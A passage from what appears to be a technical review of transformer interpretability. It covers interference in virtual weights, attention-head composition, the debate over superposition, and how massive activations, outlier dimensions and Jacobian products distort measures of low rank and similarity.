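For comparison, the model's test loss is 3.38 nats. Removing 85% of the weights still leaves about 50 million, seventeen times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average and 12.7% had no effect. But keeping an estimated 2.4% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness.

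Scaling the sample up to all 331 million weights also gives a rough estimate of the harm from interference. The harmful weights would add about 0.5 nats to the loss if their effects simply added up. The same calculation for the helpful weights gives a reduction of 6.1 nats, but the model's actual loss is only 4.9 nats lower than that of guessing uniformly, so the effects don't quite add up this way.

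Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference won't be enough to make the model readable, and suspect that a different set of features would give a sparser description. Their model was small and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so larger models may behave differently. Measuring helpfulness for every connection would be impractical in a much larger model.

### Connections between attention heads

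The output of an attention head can affect a later head through its keys, its queries or its values. Researchers call these K-, Q- and V-composition. Wang measures each with

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F},$$

where $W$ is the earlier head's value-output product and $R$ is the matrix through which the later head reads the stream. $C^2$ is a weighted average of squared cosines between the directions that one head writes and the other reads. If one head's directions were rotated at random, the expected value of $C^2$ would be exactly $1/d$, whatever the singular values, so the chance level of $C$ in GPT-2 small is about 0.036.

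The table shows the shares of head pairs at least two standard deviations above and below chance. In randomly initialised models, each share was 2–3%.

| | GPT-2 small, above / below | Pythia-6.9B, above / below |
|---|---|---|
| K-composition | 55% / 34% | 84% / 4% |
| Q-composition | 61% / 27% | 50% / 10% |
| V-composition | 25% / 65% | 31% / 50% |

Trained heads are clearly not arranged at random, but a statistically significant deviation from chance can be tiny, because averaging over many directions reduces chance variation. If each matrix had 64 equal singular values, the standard deviation of $C^2$ would be about 2% of its mean, and a pair 4% above chance would count as significant. Nearly half of GPT-2 small's head connections are significantly above chance, which is too many for a list of circuits.

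Wang therefore selects connections by comparing each pair with other trained pairs of the same type, separated by the same number of layers. This leaves 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections. Grouping the heads by these connections put all five known induction heads into one community of 30. Replacing the outputs of that community with their averages reduced the model's ability to copy repeated text by 94.7%, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups with the same number of heads in each layer. Replacing the outputs of only the five induction heads reduced it by 60.8%. This supports the grouping but doesn't test individual connections. As Wang points out, the weights show which heads could communicate, but only activations can show which do on a given text.

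### The dispute over how common superposition is

Much of the early evidence for superposition came from neurons that respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread this evidence. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata also revisits a well-known circuit in which a car feature seemed to be stored across unrelated dog neurons, and reports that no later neuron reads the combination.

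Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, and that many apparent mixtures are related concepts that a neuron picked up as it developed. The audits are preliminary, and the percentage depends on the activation threshold and on what counts as one function.

Other work supports a return to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts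 at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues that superposition is different from polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several features. If two features lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1) in a layer of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, yet the features are perpendicular and don't interfere. Superposition can also occur without polysemanticity, because neurons that each respond to a single feature still share the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons writing to 768 dimensions, so their output directions can't all be perpendicular. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where there is much more need for compression, but not in the MLP neurons, partly because having it everywhere would create too much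 noise.

If Cammarata is right about neurons, researchers could compute virtual weights between them without training a dictionary of features, which would remove one source of error. Interference in the residual stream would remain, as in the false connection from "IN" to "utions", which doesn't involve any neurons.

The amount of interference also depends on how many neurons are active at once. If $k$ neurons write unrelated unit vectors to a $d$-dimensional stream, their combined contribution along any other fixed direction has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k/d}$, which is 0.36 for 100 neurons and 768 dimensions. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay and also from Goodfire, reports that removing the weakest 92.2% of activations among the expert neurons of a Qwen model raised its loss by only 2.9%. Expert neurons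 belong to blocks that the model switches on only for some tokens.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models using the same 2.9% limit. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The largest model's residual stream has only a few thousand dimensions. If the 286,000 neurons wrote equally strong, unrelated vectors to it, the noise along any one direction would be several times larger than a single neuron's output. Many of them probably write related directions that later components read together. If so, the virtual weight between two individual neurons would reveal little about what the model computes.

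## Low dimension in activations and outputs, and how outliers produce it

A few huge numbers can make a model's activations look almost one-dimensional. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found such numbers in many models and called them massive activations. They count a number as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median in its layer. In LLaMA-2 7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 numbers per layer, and at most four are massive. The largest is about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. The massive activations all occur in two coordinates of the residual stream, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

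The model depends on these values, but they carry almost no information about the text. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the values to their averages, perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 5.47. Setting them to zero made perplexity infinite and reduced average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%. One example of such values is the very large vector that Cancedda found at the first token, which later heads use as an attention sink.

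*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced the outlier values to one or two early blocks, mainly their MLPs. For the affected tokens, each affected output coordinate $k$ of the MLP is roughly $\lambda_k (s \cdot h)^2$, where $h$ is the normalised input and $s$ is a direction that all these coordinates nearly share. A token whose input lines up with $s$ therefore produces large values in all of them at once, in nearly fixed proportions. These values stay in the residual stream until one or a few late blocks cancel them by adding the opposite values.

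Sun, Canziani and colleagues also suppressed massive activations by changing the normalisation, without making the model worse at language modelling. However, *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models that had a separate, protected channel for their predictions, and massive activations formed again inside it. The two results are compatible if massive activations are a convenient solution under the standard design but unnecessary under some others. The coordinates where they appear seem arbitrary. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three Pythia-410M models trained from different random seeds and found no overlap between the models' three largest coordinates.

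Outlier dimensions are coordinates that are large at most tokens, whereas massive activations occur at only a few. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA-2 7B and 25 in the 13B model, and none of them held massive activations. According to *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025), outlier dimensions in the last layer mostly help the model predict frequent words.

### What one large coordinate does to a covariance

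Suppose activations have 100 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The table shows the effect of changing one coordinate. The covariances are exact, so there is no sampling error.

| Change to one coordinate | Average cosine of two tokens | Variance share of top direction | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1% | 100 |
| Mean of 20, data not centred | 0.80 | 80% | 1.6 |
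| Mean of 20, data centred | 0 | 1% | 100 |
| Standard deviation of 20 | 0 | 80% | 1.6 |
| Value of 1,000 at one token in 1,000, data centred | about 0 | 91% | 1.2 |

Centring removes the effect of a large mean but not of a large standard deviation. In the fourth row, the average cosine is 0, but whether two tokens look similar depends mostly on whether they have the same sign in the coordinate with the large standard deviation. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation fixes this. In the last row, 999 of the 1,000 tokens vary exactly as much as before, and the simplest remedy is to leave out the other token.

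Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a general version of the last row. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's activation, and let $R$ be the sum of the squared lengths of the others. Let $\alpha$ be the average squared cosine between the first activation and the others, weighted by their squared lengths. If the activations are the rows of a matrix, multiplying it by a unit vector along the first activation gives an output of squared length $M + \alpha R$, so

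$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R, \qquad \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2} \ge \frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R}.$$

In the example, $M$ is a million and $R$ is about 100,000, so the top direction holds at least 91% of the total even if $\alpha$ is zero.

The theorem explains the compression valley, in which the entropy of the singular values drops in the middle layers and later recovers. In LLaMA-3 8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first MLP's output at the first token only. The entropy then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared.

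They propose that models compress information in their middle layers. Their theorem weakens the case for this, because a single token can cause the drop in entropy even if the other activations are as varied as before. Recomputing the entropy without the first token would show whether the other activations are compressed too.

Different choices of tokens may also explain why two studies disagree about LLaMA-3 8B. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that the model's activations reach only 30 to 40, and that hundreds of components are needed to explain half or more of their variance. In models with very large middle-layer activations, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, one or two components are enough. But Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found very large first-token activations in almost every layer of LLaMA-3 8B.

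### Cosine similarity and anisotropy

Activations are anisotropic if two randomly chosen tokens have a high cosine similarity on average. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) showed that the anisotropy in four 12-layer language models came from a few coordinates. Researchers had previously taken anisotropy to mean that all activations lie in a narrow cone. In GPT-2's final layer, the average cosine similarity of random pairs was 0.885. One coordinate contributed 76% of that, and three contributed 97%. In one layer of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed 99.6%.

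These coordinates also largely determine which tokens look similar. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate from BERT's layer 11, the new cosine similarities explained less than 5% of the variance in the original ones. They also set the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity to zero, and found that these coordinates did not dominate the models' predictions. Standardising each coordinate (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation) brought the similarities closer to human judgements.

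Outliers can also affect comparisons between stages of training. Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tracked the exponentiated entropy of the covariance eigenvalues for the last token of 15,000 sequences. In OLMo and Pythia models, this measure fell sharply early in training, grew two- to threefold, and then declined. The growth coincided with memorisation of short phrases, and the decline with better answers to factual questions. McClendon and colleagues found that outliers follow a different schedule. In Pythia-410M, the gap between the few largest coordinates at the sink token and the rest kept widening until the end of training, and weight decay controlled when the overall scale of activations stopped growing. Li and colleagues' use of the last token excludes massive activations at the first token,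 but outlier dimensions could still contribute to the decline. Repeating their measurement on standardised coordinates would test this.

### MLPs that look linear

A high R² can hide the same problem. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) measures how well a linear map can approximate each of the 36 MLPs in GPT-2, Pythia-160M and llama-160m, which all have 12 layers and a width of 768. For each one, Whipp collected about 15,000 inputs and outputs on Wikipedia text and solved exactly for the best linear map plus a constant. R² is the share of output variance this map explains on held-out tokens.

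The scores varied widely even within a model. In GPT-2, block 2 scored 0.996 and block 8 scored 0.22 (counting from 0). Pythia-160M has the same width and activation function, yet its block 1 scored 0.45 while GPT-2's scored 0.95, so each model learns its own degree of linearity. The pattern across blocks was nearly the same on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles.

The covariance of GPT-2's MLP inputs had a condition number of about 30 million, which makes gradient descent very slow. After 3,000 steps, a linear map trained by gradient descent had an R² of about 0.25 on block 1, while the exact solution reached 0.95. The lower R² would have wrongly suggested that the block was strongly nonlinear.

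Whipp also computed two other measures for each fit. The effective rank is the smallest rank at which a linear map reaches 90% of the full map's R². The per-feature R² scores each of the 768 output coordinates separately, and the table gives the median.

| Block | R² | Median per-feature R² | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, block 2 | 0.996 | 0.16 | 1 |
| GPT-2, block 1 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 1 |
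| Pythia, block 3 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Pythia, block 11 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 4 |
| llama, block 0 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 193 |
| GPT-2, block 0 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 202 |
| Pythia, block 0 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 376 |

The blocks with high R² fall into two groups, one with effective ranks of about 1 to 6 and one with effective ranks of about 190 to 380. R² doesn't distinguish the groups, and per-feature R² does so only partly, since it is 0.63 for both a block of effective rank 1 and one of effective rank 202. Per-feature R² shows how linear a typical coordinate is. In Pythia's block 11, most coordinates are close to linear, although a few directions hold most of the variance. In GPT-2's block 2, the typical coordinate is barely linear, with an R² of 0.16. If the other coordinates also average 0.16, a single direction must hold about 99.5% of the output variance for the overall R² to reach 0.996.

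Massive activations are a likely cause of the low rank. The low-rank blocks that Whipp lists are blocks 1 and 2 in GPT-2 and blocks 3 and 11 in the other two models. These are near the beginning and end of the network, where MLPs usually create and cancel massive activations. A linear map that did little more than detect the first token could then explain most of the variance. Refitting without the first token of each sequence would test this.

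A high R² also doesn't mean that a linear map can safely replace the MLP. Replacing the MLP in llama's block 0 raised perplexity by 76, even though the linear map had an R² of 0.96, while replacing the one in GPT-2's block 1 raised it by only 0.77. R² gives little weight to low-variance directions, which later layers may depend on. Two blocks of the larger TinyLlama-1.1B had an R² of only 0.04 to 0.07, so near-linear blocks may occur only in small models.

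### Low-rank activations from full-rank weights

Activations can have low rank even when the weights that produce them don't. If a layer computes $y = Wx + b$, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(y) = W\,\mathrm{Cov}(x)\,W^\top .$$

If $W$ is a rotation, all its singular values are 1 and the outputs have the same covariance eigenvalues as the inputs, so any low rank in the outputs comes from the inputs. A matrix can also concentrate the variance further without having low rank itself. Suppose the inputs have variances of 10 and 1 along two perpendicular directions, and $W$ stretches the first by a factor of 3 and leaves the second unchanged. The output variances are 90 and 1, so the first direction's share of the total variance rises from 91% to 99%. Trained weights may well do this, since Staats and colleagues found that the largest singular directions of many weight matrices overlap with the main directions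 of their inputs.

In *Compressing Transformers*, Yu and Wu (2023) counted the directions needed to keep 90% of the energy (the variance, for activations) in DeiT-B, a transformer for images. In the layers they examined, the outputs needed a smaller share of their dimensions than the inputs or the weights, which were almost full-rank. By approximating the outputs instead of the weights, they removed a third of the model's parameters and lost only 0.23% in accuracy. *Lillama* (2024) and *Adaptive Feature-based Low-Rank Compression of Large Language Models via Bayesian Optimization* (2024) report the same contrast in language models. "Low" is relative, and *Understanding Transformers for Time Series* (2025) describes text and image inputs as high-rank compared with time series.

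### Low rank without a simple cause

It is tempting to explain a low-rank dataset by a few underlying factors, such as a handful of topics behind a table of word counts. Udell and Townsend (2017), in *Why are Big Data Matrices Approximately Low Rank?*, proved that there may be no such factors. Suppose every row of an $m \times n$ table has a hidden vector $\alpha_i$, every column has a hidden vector $\beta_j$, and each entry is $f(\alpha_i, \beta_j)$ for some smooth function $f$. The hidden vectors must be bounded, but they can have very many dimensions. For any tolerance $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, some matrix matches every entry of the table to within $\epsilon$ times the largest magnitude of $f$, and its rank is at most (rounded up)

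$$8K^2 \log(m+n+1), \qquad K = 1 + \frac{2}{\epsilon}\,(1 + C_u + C_v).$$

The constants $C_u$ and $C_v$ don't depend on the size of the table, so this rank grows only logarithmically as the table gets larger.

The proof first uses a Taylor expansion of $f$ to write each entry as a dot product of two very long vectors, one for the row and one for the column. It then applies the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees a projection to far fewer dimensions that approximately preserves all these dot products. The number of dimensions needed depends on the logarithm of the number of vectors, not on their length.

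This is a weaker kind of low rank than the earlier measures, because it limits the error in each entry but not in the singular values. Udell and Townsend point out that a similar theorem holds for every matrix, including the identity, whose equal singular values give it the highest possible participation ratio. With a tolerance of 0.1, their bound for the identity is below full rank only when the width exceeds about 87,000.

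Budzinskiy (2024), in *When big data actually are low-rank*, corrected their claim that the bound doesn't depend on the dimension of the hidden vectors. But $C_u$ and $C_v$ grow very quickly with that dimension. The claim still holds for some narrower classes, such as smooth functions of the dot product or of the distance between the two hidden vectors.

Even then the ranks can be large. When the entries are dot products and the tolerance is 0.1, Budzinskiy gets a bound of 21,713 for a 100,000 by 100,000 table. Most models' activations have fewer dimensions than that, so the theorem doesn't directly explain why they have low rank. But it shows that a process with many hidden variables can produce data that look low-rank, so low rank alone is weak evidence for a simple mechanism.

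### Low rank in a model's outputs

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2026), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, looked for low rank without reading activations at all. They take a set of histories, which are the beginnings of texts, and a set of futures, which are possible continuations. They append each future $f$ to each history $h$ and record the model's scores for the next token $z$:

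$$L_{h,(f,z)} = \log \Pr(z \mid h f) - \frac{1}{|\Sigma|}\sum_{z'} \log \Pr(z' \mid h f),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the vocabulary. The extended logit matrix has one row per history and one column for each pair of a future and a token. If the history is "The capital of France" and the future is "lies on the river", one entry is the score of "Seine".

For a single future, the rank can't exceed the width of the model, because the unembedding matrix computes each history's scores from one vector of that width. Low rank across many futures is an empirical finding that doesn't obviously follow from the architecture, because the model processes the history and future together in every layer and might use different directions for different futures.

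The experiments used up to 10,000 histories and futures and kept the 50 most likely tokens after each future. The singular values roughly followed a power law, $\sigma_i \approx C\, i^{-a}$, with $a \approx 0.536$ for the trained OLMo-7B and $a \approx 0.374$ for OLMo-1B before training. If these laws held exactly for 10,000 singular values, the top 100 would account for about 62% of the sum of squares in the trained 7B model and 25% in the untrained 1B model. The exponent stayed almost the same as the matrix grew.

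The squares of the singular values fall as $i^{-2a}$, so their sum stays finite in an infinite matrix only if $a$ is above 0.5. For any chosen relative error, some fixed rank is then enough, no matter how large the matrix. But with $a = 0.536$, capturing 90% of that sum in an infinite matrix would take about 40 trillion directions. The measured exponents are also close enough to 0.5 that a small error could change the conclusion. The contrast with the untrained model is stronger evidence than the extrapolation to infinite matrices.

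The low-rank structure can be used to generate text. Golowich and colleagues approximate the row for a target prompt as a weighted sum of the rows for other histories. At each step, they append the text generated so far to each of those histories, combine the resulting logits with the same weights, and sample the next token. They compared the results with OLMo-1B's own predictions by summing the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, over 15 tokens.

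| Method | Histories from Wikipedia | Histories of shuffled tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of other histories | 2.85 | 4.95 |
| Same, with weights fitted on the next token only | 10.79 | 14.41 |
| An earlier training checkpoint | 6.46 | 6.55 |
| The model with a context of 5 tokens | 17.77 | 17.56 |

The weighted sum did best even when the histories were nonsense. But finding the weights required running the model on the target prompt followed by many futures. Golowich and colleagues expect that a different model could supply the weights, but leave this to future work. They did find that the main directions in the space of histories overlapped between models, and between real and nonsense futures.

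The extended logit matrix is computed only from output probabilities, so two models with the same outputs have the same matrix, whatever their internal coordinates. An outlier dimension can't distort it the way it distorts a covariance of activations. However, the matrix doesn't identify where in the network the structure arises, and its contents depend on the choice of texts and tokens. The formula also centres the scores over the vocabulary but not over histories, so whatever the histories have in common could account for one large singular value.

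Golowich and colleagues also proved that a model has a logit matrix of rank at most $d$ exactly when a simpler model can reproduce the original model. The simpler model updates a vector of length $d$ by multiplying it by a matrix that depends on the latest token and its position. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) uses this equivalence to study how such models can be learned from queries. Real language models meet the rank condition only approximately.

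### Curves that principal component analysis creates

Principal component analysis finds the eigenvectors of a covariance matrix and plots the data along the leading ones. On ordered data, it can produce smooth waves even when nothing in the data oscillates. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of High Dimensional Random Walks with Comparison to Neural Network Training*, worked out the case of a random walk, in which every step has a random direction. In many dimensions, the position along the $k$-th component after $t$ of $T$ steps is approximately proportional to

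$$\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{T}\right),$$

and the component's share of the variance is $6/(\pi^2 k^2)$. The first two components therefore hold 61% and 15%. Because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola.

The participation ratio of such a walk is 2.5, however many dimensions it has. Every step is random, but the clean arc and low participation ratio could easily lead a researcher to believe that the process follows a simple curve. The residual stream is also a running total of updates, so one token's path through the layers of a deep model would look like this too if the layers added unrelated vectors of similar size.

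*Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) showed that smoothness or shifts in time can produce the same kind of wave. Its examples come from neuroscience, but activations ordered by token position could have the same problem if neighbouring positions have similar activations. Ordinary cross-validation doesn't flag the waves as artifacts, because new data with the same smoothness produce them again.

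### Similarity scores that depend on a few directions

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) scores the similarity of two sets of activations, such as two layers' responses to the same tokens, from 0 to 1. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues introduced it for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). After centring, let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of the first layer along its $i$-th principal component, and let $a_i$ be the tokens' positions along that component, scaled to a unit vector. Let $\mu_j$ and $b_j$ be the same quantities for the second layer. The linear version of CKA is

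$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i \mu_j (a_i \cdot b_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}.$$

CKA weights each match between two layers' components by the product of their variances. Suppose both layers have one component with variance 100 and ninety-nine with variance 1. If they share only the large component and the others are all perpendicular, CKA is $100^2/(100^2 + 99) \approx 0.99$, so the layers look almost identical even though 99 of their 100 components are unrelated.

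Massive activations would have an even stronger effect. If two layers both have the value of 1,000 from the earlier table at the same token, their CKA is about 0.998, even if all their other activations are unrelated. The two massive values can be in different coordinates, because CKA compares patterns across tokens and ignores rotations of the activations.

Large image classifiers have a similar problem. CKA often shows a block of consecutive layers that look nearly identical. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced these blocks to a small group of images that dominate the first principal component, for example because they share a background colour. Which images dominated could change with the random seed. In a language model, a block of similar middle layers could likewise reflect a massive activation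 that persists across layers, so recomputing CKA without the first token is a useful check.

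## How a chain of layers loses rank in a single context

A small change to an activation passes through every later layer before it reaches the output. Each layer may stretch some directions only slightly more than others, but these differences compound across layers. The output can therefore respond strongly only to changes in a few directions, even if the activations vary in many.

Layer $\ell$ adds an update to the residual stream, so its Jacobian is the identity $I$ plus the Jacobian of the update, $R_\ell$. For a change that stays at one token position, the chain rule gives the Jacobian across $L$ layers as

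$$J = (I + R_L)(I + R_{L-1})\cdots(I + R_1).$$

Each $R_\ell$ depends on the activation that enters its layer, so every context has its own product.

Suppose every layer scales the same two perpendicular directions, one by a factor of 1.1 and the other by 0.9. Each layer has a condition number of about 1.2, close to the ideal value of 1. After 30 layers the factors are $1.1^{30} \approx 17.4$ and $0.9^{30} \approx 0.042$, and the condition number is about 410. With 100 directions whose factors are evenly spaced between 0.9 and 1.1, the participation ratio falls from 99 for one layer to about 18 for thirty, although no single layer discards any direction.

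This requires the layers to stretch the same directions. If each layer stretched the direction that the previous one shrank, the condition number after 30 layers would be 1. If each layer's two perpendicular directions were random within the plane, the condition number would typically be about 3. The loss of rank depends on both how well conditioned each layer is and how the layers line up.

### Growth per layer

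The finite-time Lyapunov exponents of a chain of $T$ layers are the logarithms of its singular values, divided by the number of layers:

$$\chi_i = \frac{1}{T}\log \sigma_i(J).$$

In the example, the exponents are $\log 1.1 \approx 0.095$ and $\log 0.9 \approx -0.105$. The gap between them is about 0.2 per layer, and $e^{0.2 \times 30} \approx 403$, which matches the condition number of about 410 up to rounding. These exponents come from the study of chaotic systems such as the weather, where a positive exponent means that nearby states separate exponentially. The classical definition lets the number of steps go to infinity. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) points out that only the finite-time version applies to a transformer, because it has a fixed number of layers.

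Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, measured the largest exponent in two small Pythia models at several stages of training, using eight prompts and contexts of 16 tokens. The layer exponents in the table exclude growth in the length of the stream. Coherence is the ratio of the logarithm of the whole stack's largest singular value to the sum of the logarithms of the individual layers' largest singular values. It equals 1 if the direction each layer stretches most is mapped onto the direction the next layer stretches most.

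| | Pythia-70M, untrained → trained | Pythia-160M, untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Average exponent of a single layer | 0.75 → 2.32 | 0.59 → 2.17 |
| Exponent of the whole stack | 0.87 → about 1.1 | 0.45 → 0.58 |
| Coherence | 0.67 → 0.36 | 0.52 → 0.22 |

Training made the individual layers much more sensitive, but the sensitivity of the whole stack changed little because the layers became less aligned. In the trained 160M model, the figures imply that a typical layer stretches its top direction by a factor of about 14. Twelve such layers, perfectly aligned, would multiply a change by more than ten trillion, while the real stack multiplies it by about a thousand. These measurements cover only the largest singular value, so they don't show how many directions survive.

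### Skip connections and normalisation

The identity in each factor comes from the skip connection, the route by which the residual stream passes a layer unchanged. Multiplying out the product shows what it contributes:

$$J = I + \sum_{\ell} R_\ell + \sum_{k > \ell} R_k R_\ell + \dots$$

The first term has full rank, and the long products at the end of the series lose the most rank. In *Transforming Rank*, Everett (2026) studied this trade-off in untrained stacks of 48 feedforward blocks (MLPs without attention). Without skip connections, the effective rank, computed with Roy and Vetterli's formula, collapsed with depth. With a skip around every group of four blocks, it fell within each group and partly recovered at the group's end, because the skip adds back the Jacobian from before the group. Scaling down the updates preserved even more rank, but it also makes the short terms of the series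 dominate, so the network behaves more like a collection of shallow networks than a deep one.

Normalisation changes the Jacobian in two ways. The most common form, RMSNorm, divides a vector by its root-mean-square size. Leaving out the learned scale factors, the operation and its derivative are

$$y = \sqrt d\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}, \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = \frac{\sqrt d}{\lVert x\rVert}\left(I - \frac{x x^\top}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right).$$

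The bracket removes the direction of $x$, because lengthening $x$ leaves $y$ unchanged. For example, if $x = (3, 4)$ and we drop the factor $\sqrt d$, the output is $(0.6, 0.8)$. A small step along $x$ leaves this output unchanged, while a step of 0.05 at right angles to $x$ moves it by 0.01. *Chaos in reason* (2026) and *A Geometric Analysis of Sign-Magnitude Asymmetry in a ReLU + RMSNorm Block* (2026) both derive this projection. Software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so in practice the removal is only almost exact.

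Most current models normalise only the copy of the stream that enters attention or the MLP, a design known as Pre-Norm. The skip connection still carries a change along $x$ forward with a gain of 1, so a model with dozens of normalisation steps need not lose dozens of directions. Each update loses one direction out of thousands, and Everett found that the effect on rank was negligible.

The factor $1/\lVert x\rVert$ matters more. Under Pre-Norm, the stream grows with depth, so later updates become less sensitive to it and $R_\ell$ shrinks relative to the identity. In Everett's untrained Pre-Norm networks, rank levelled off at a moderate value. The original transformer instead normalised the stream after each addition (Post-Norm), which keeps the size of $R_\ell$ relative to the identity constant, and rank collapsed under Post-Norm.

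The same factor makes a token with a massive activation unusually insensitive. If one coordinate is 2,600 and the rest of the vector has a length of about 20, the derivative is over a hundred times smaller than it would be without that coordinate. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes that massive activations therefore serve a function during training, by reducing the gradient that reaches earlier layers through tokens under heavy gradient pressure.

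### The detached Jacobian

A Jacobian describes small changes, and multiplying it by the input doesn't generally give the output. Normalisation is an extreme case: the derivative at $(3, 4)$ maps $(3, 4)$ to zero, while the output is $(0.6, 0.8)$. Golden modifies the derivative so that the multiplication works. The method treats certain quantities as constants, fixed at the values they take for one particular input:

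- the denominator in each normalisation step,
- the gate in each MLP's activation function, which scales a linear term up or down,
- the attention weights.

With the denominator frozen at 5, normalisation becomes the matrix $I/5$, which maps $(3, 4)$ to $(0.6, 0.8)$ as required. Everything that remains in the model is linear. If the layers also have no constant offsets, the final activation is exactly

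$$y = \sum_i J_i^+ x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of input token $i$ and $J_i^+$ is its "detached" Jacobian. There is one matrix per input token, and a new set for every input sequence.

Golden tested this on Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters and found relative errors below $10^{-13}$ in double precision. An earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025), reports errors of around $10^{-6}$ in float32 and $10^{-3}$ in float16, which is what rounding alone would produce. The equation holds by algebra for any weights, including random ones, so this accuracy confirms that the code is right but isn't a finding about language models.

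Over 100 short phrases, the stable rank of the first token's matrix averaged 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. At a stable rank of 1.01, the largest singular value accounts for 99% of the sum of squared singular values. Golden also decoded the singular vectors into tokens. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama predicted "most". Its leading output vectors decoded to words such as "most" and "first", and its input vectors to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with some unrelated words. Qwen 3 14B predicted "only" for the same phrase. Its vectors decoded to unintelligible tokens in the early layers and to words like "bridge", "highway" and "exit" by layer 25, and "only" was prominent in the last layers.

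Part of this follows from the low rank. A matrix with a stable rank near 1 is close to $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$, which sends almost every input to a multiple of $u_1$. If one token's matrix supplies most of the output, $u_1$ has to point roughly along the output and will decode to the likely next words. Golden's pilot steering experiments applied the matrix for "The Golden Gate" to other phrases, and Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. If that matrix also had a stable rank near 1, it would have acted much like an ordinary steering vector.

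A bigger problem is that the detached Jacobian isn't unique. For example, the function $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ equals 6 at $(2, 3)$. Freezing $x_1$ gives the row $(0, 2)$, and freezing $x_2$ gives $(3, 0)$. The dot product of either row with $(2, 3)$ is 6, but the rows are perpendicular, and neither is the true gradient, $(3, 2)$. The MLPs in Llama also multiply two functions of the input, and Golden's method freezes one of them. Freezing the attention weights likewise leaves out every effect of changing where a head attends.

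For any nonzero input $x$ and output $y$, the rank-one matrix $y x^\top/\lVert x\rVert^2$ maps $x$ exactly to $y$. We therefore can't tell from exact reproduction whether the low rank comes from the model or from the choice of what to freeze. Applying the same procedure to an untrained copy of the model would help distinguish the two. Golden also notes that the matrix changes drastically a short distance from its input, so its singular values shouldn't be read as measures of sensitivity.

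### Eigenvalues and rank in larger models

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the true Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B for 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text. In Llama, the condition number of a single layer's Jacobian was around a million in the earliest layers, between 100 and 1,000 in the middle, and up to a million again near the end.

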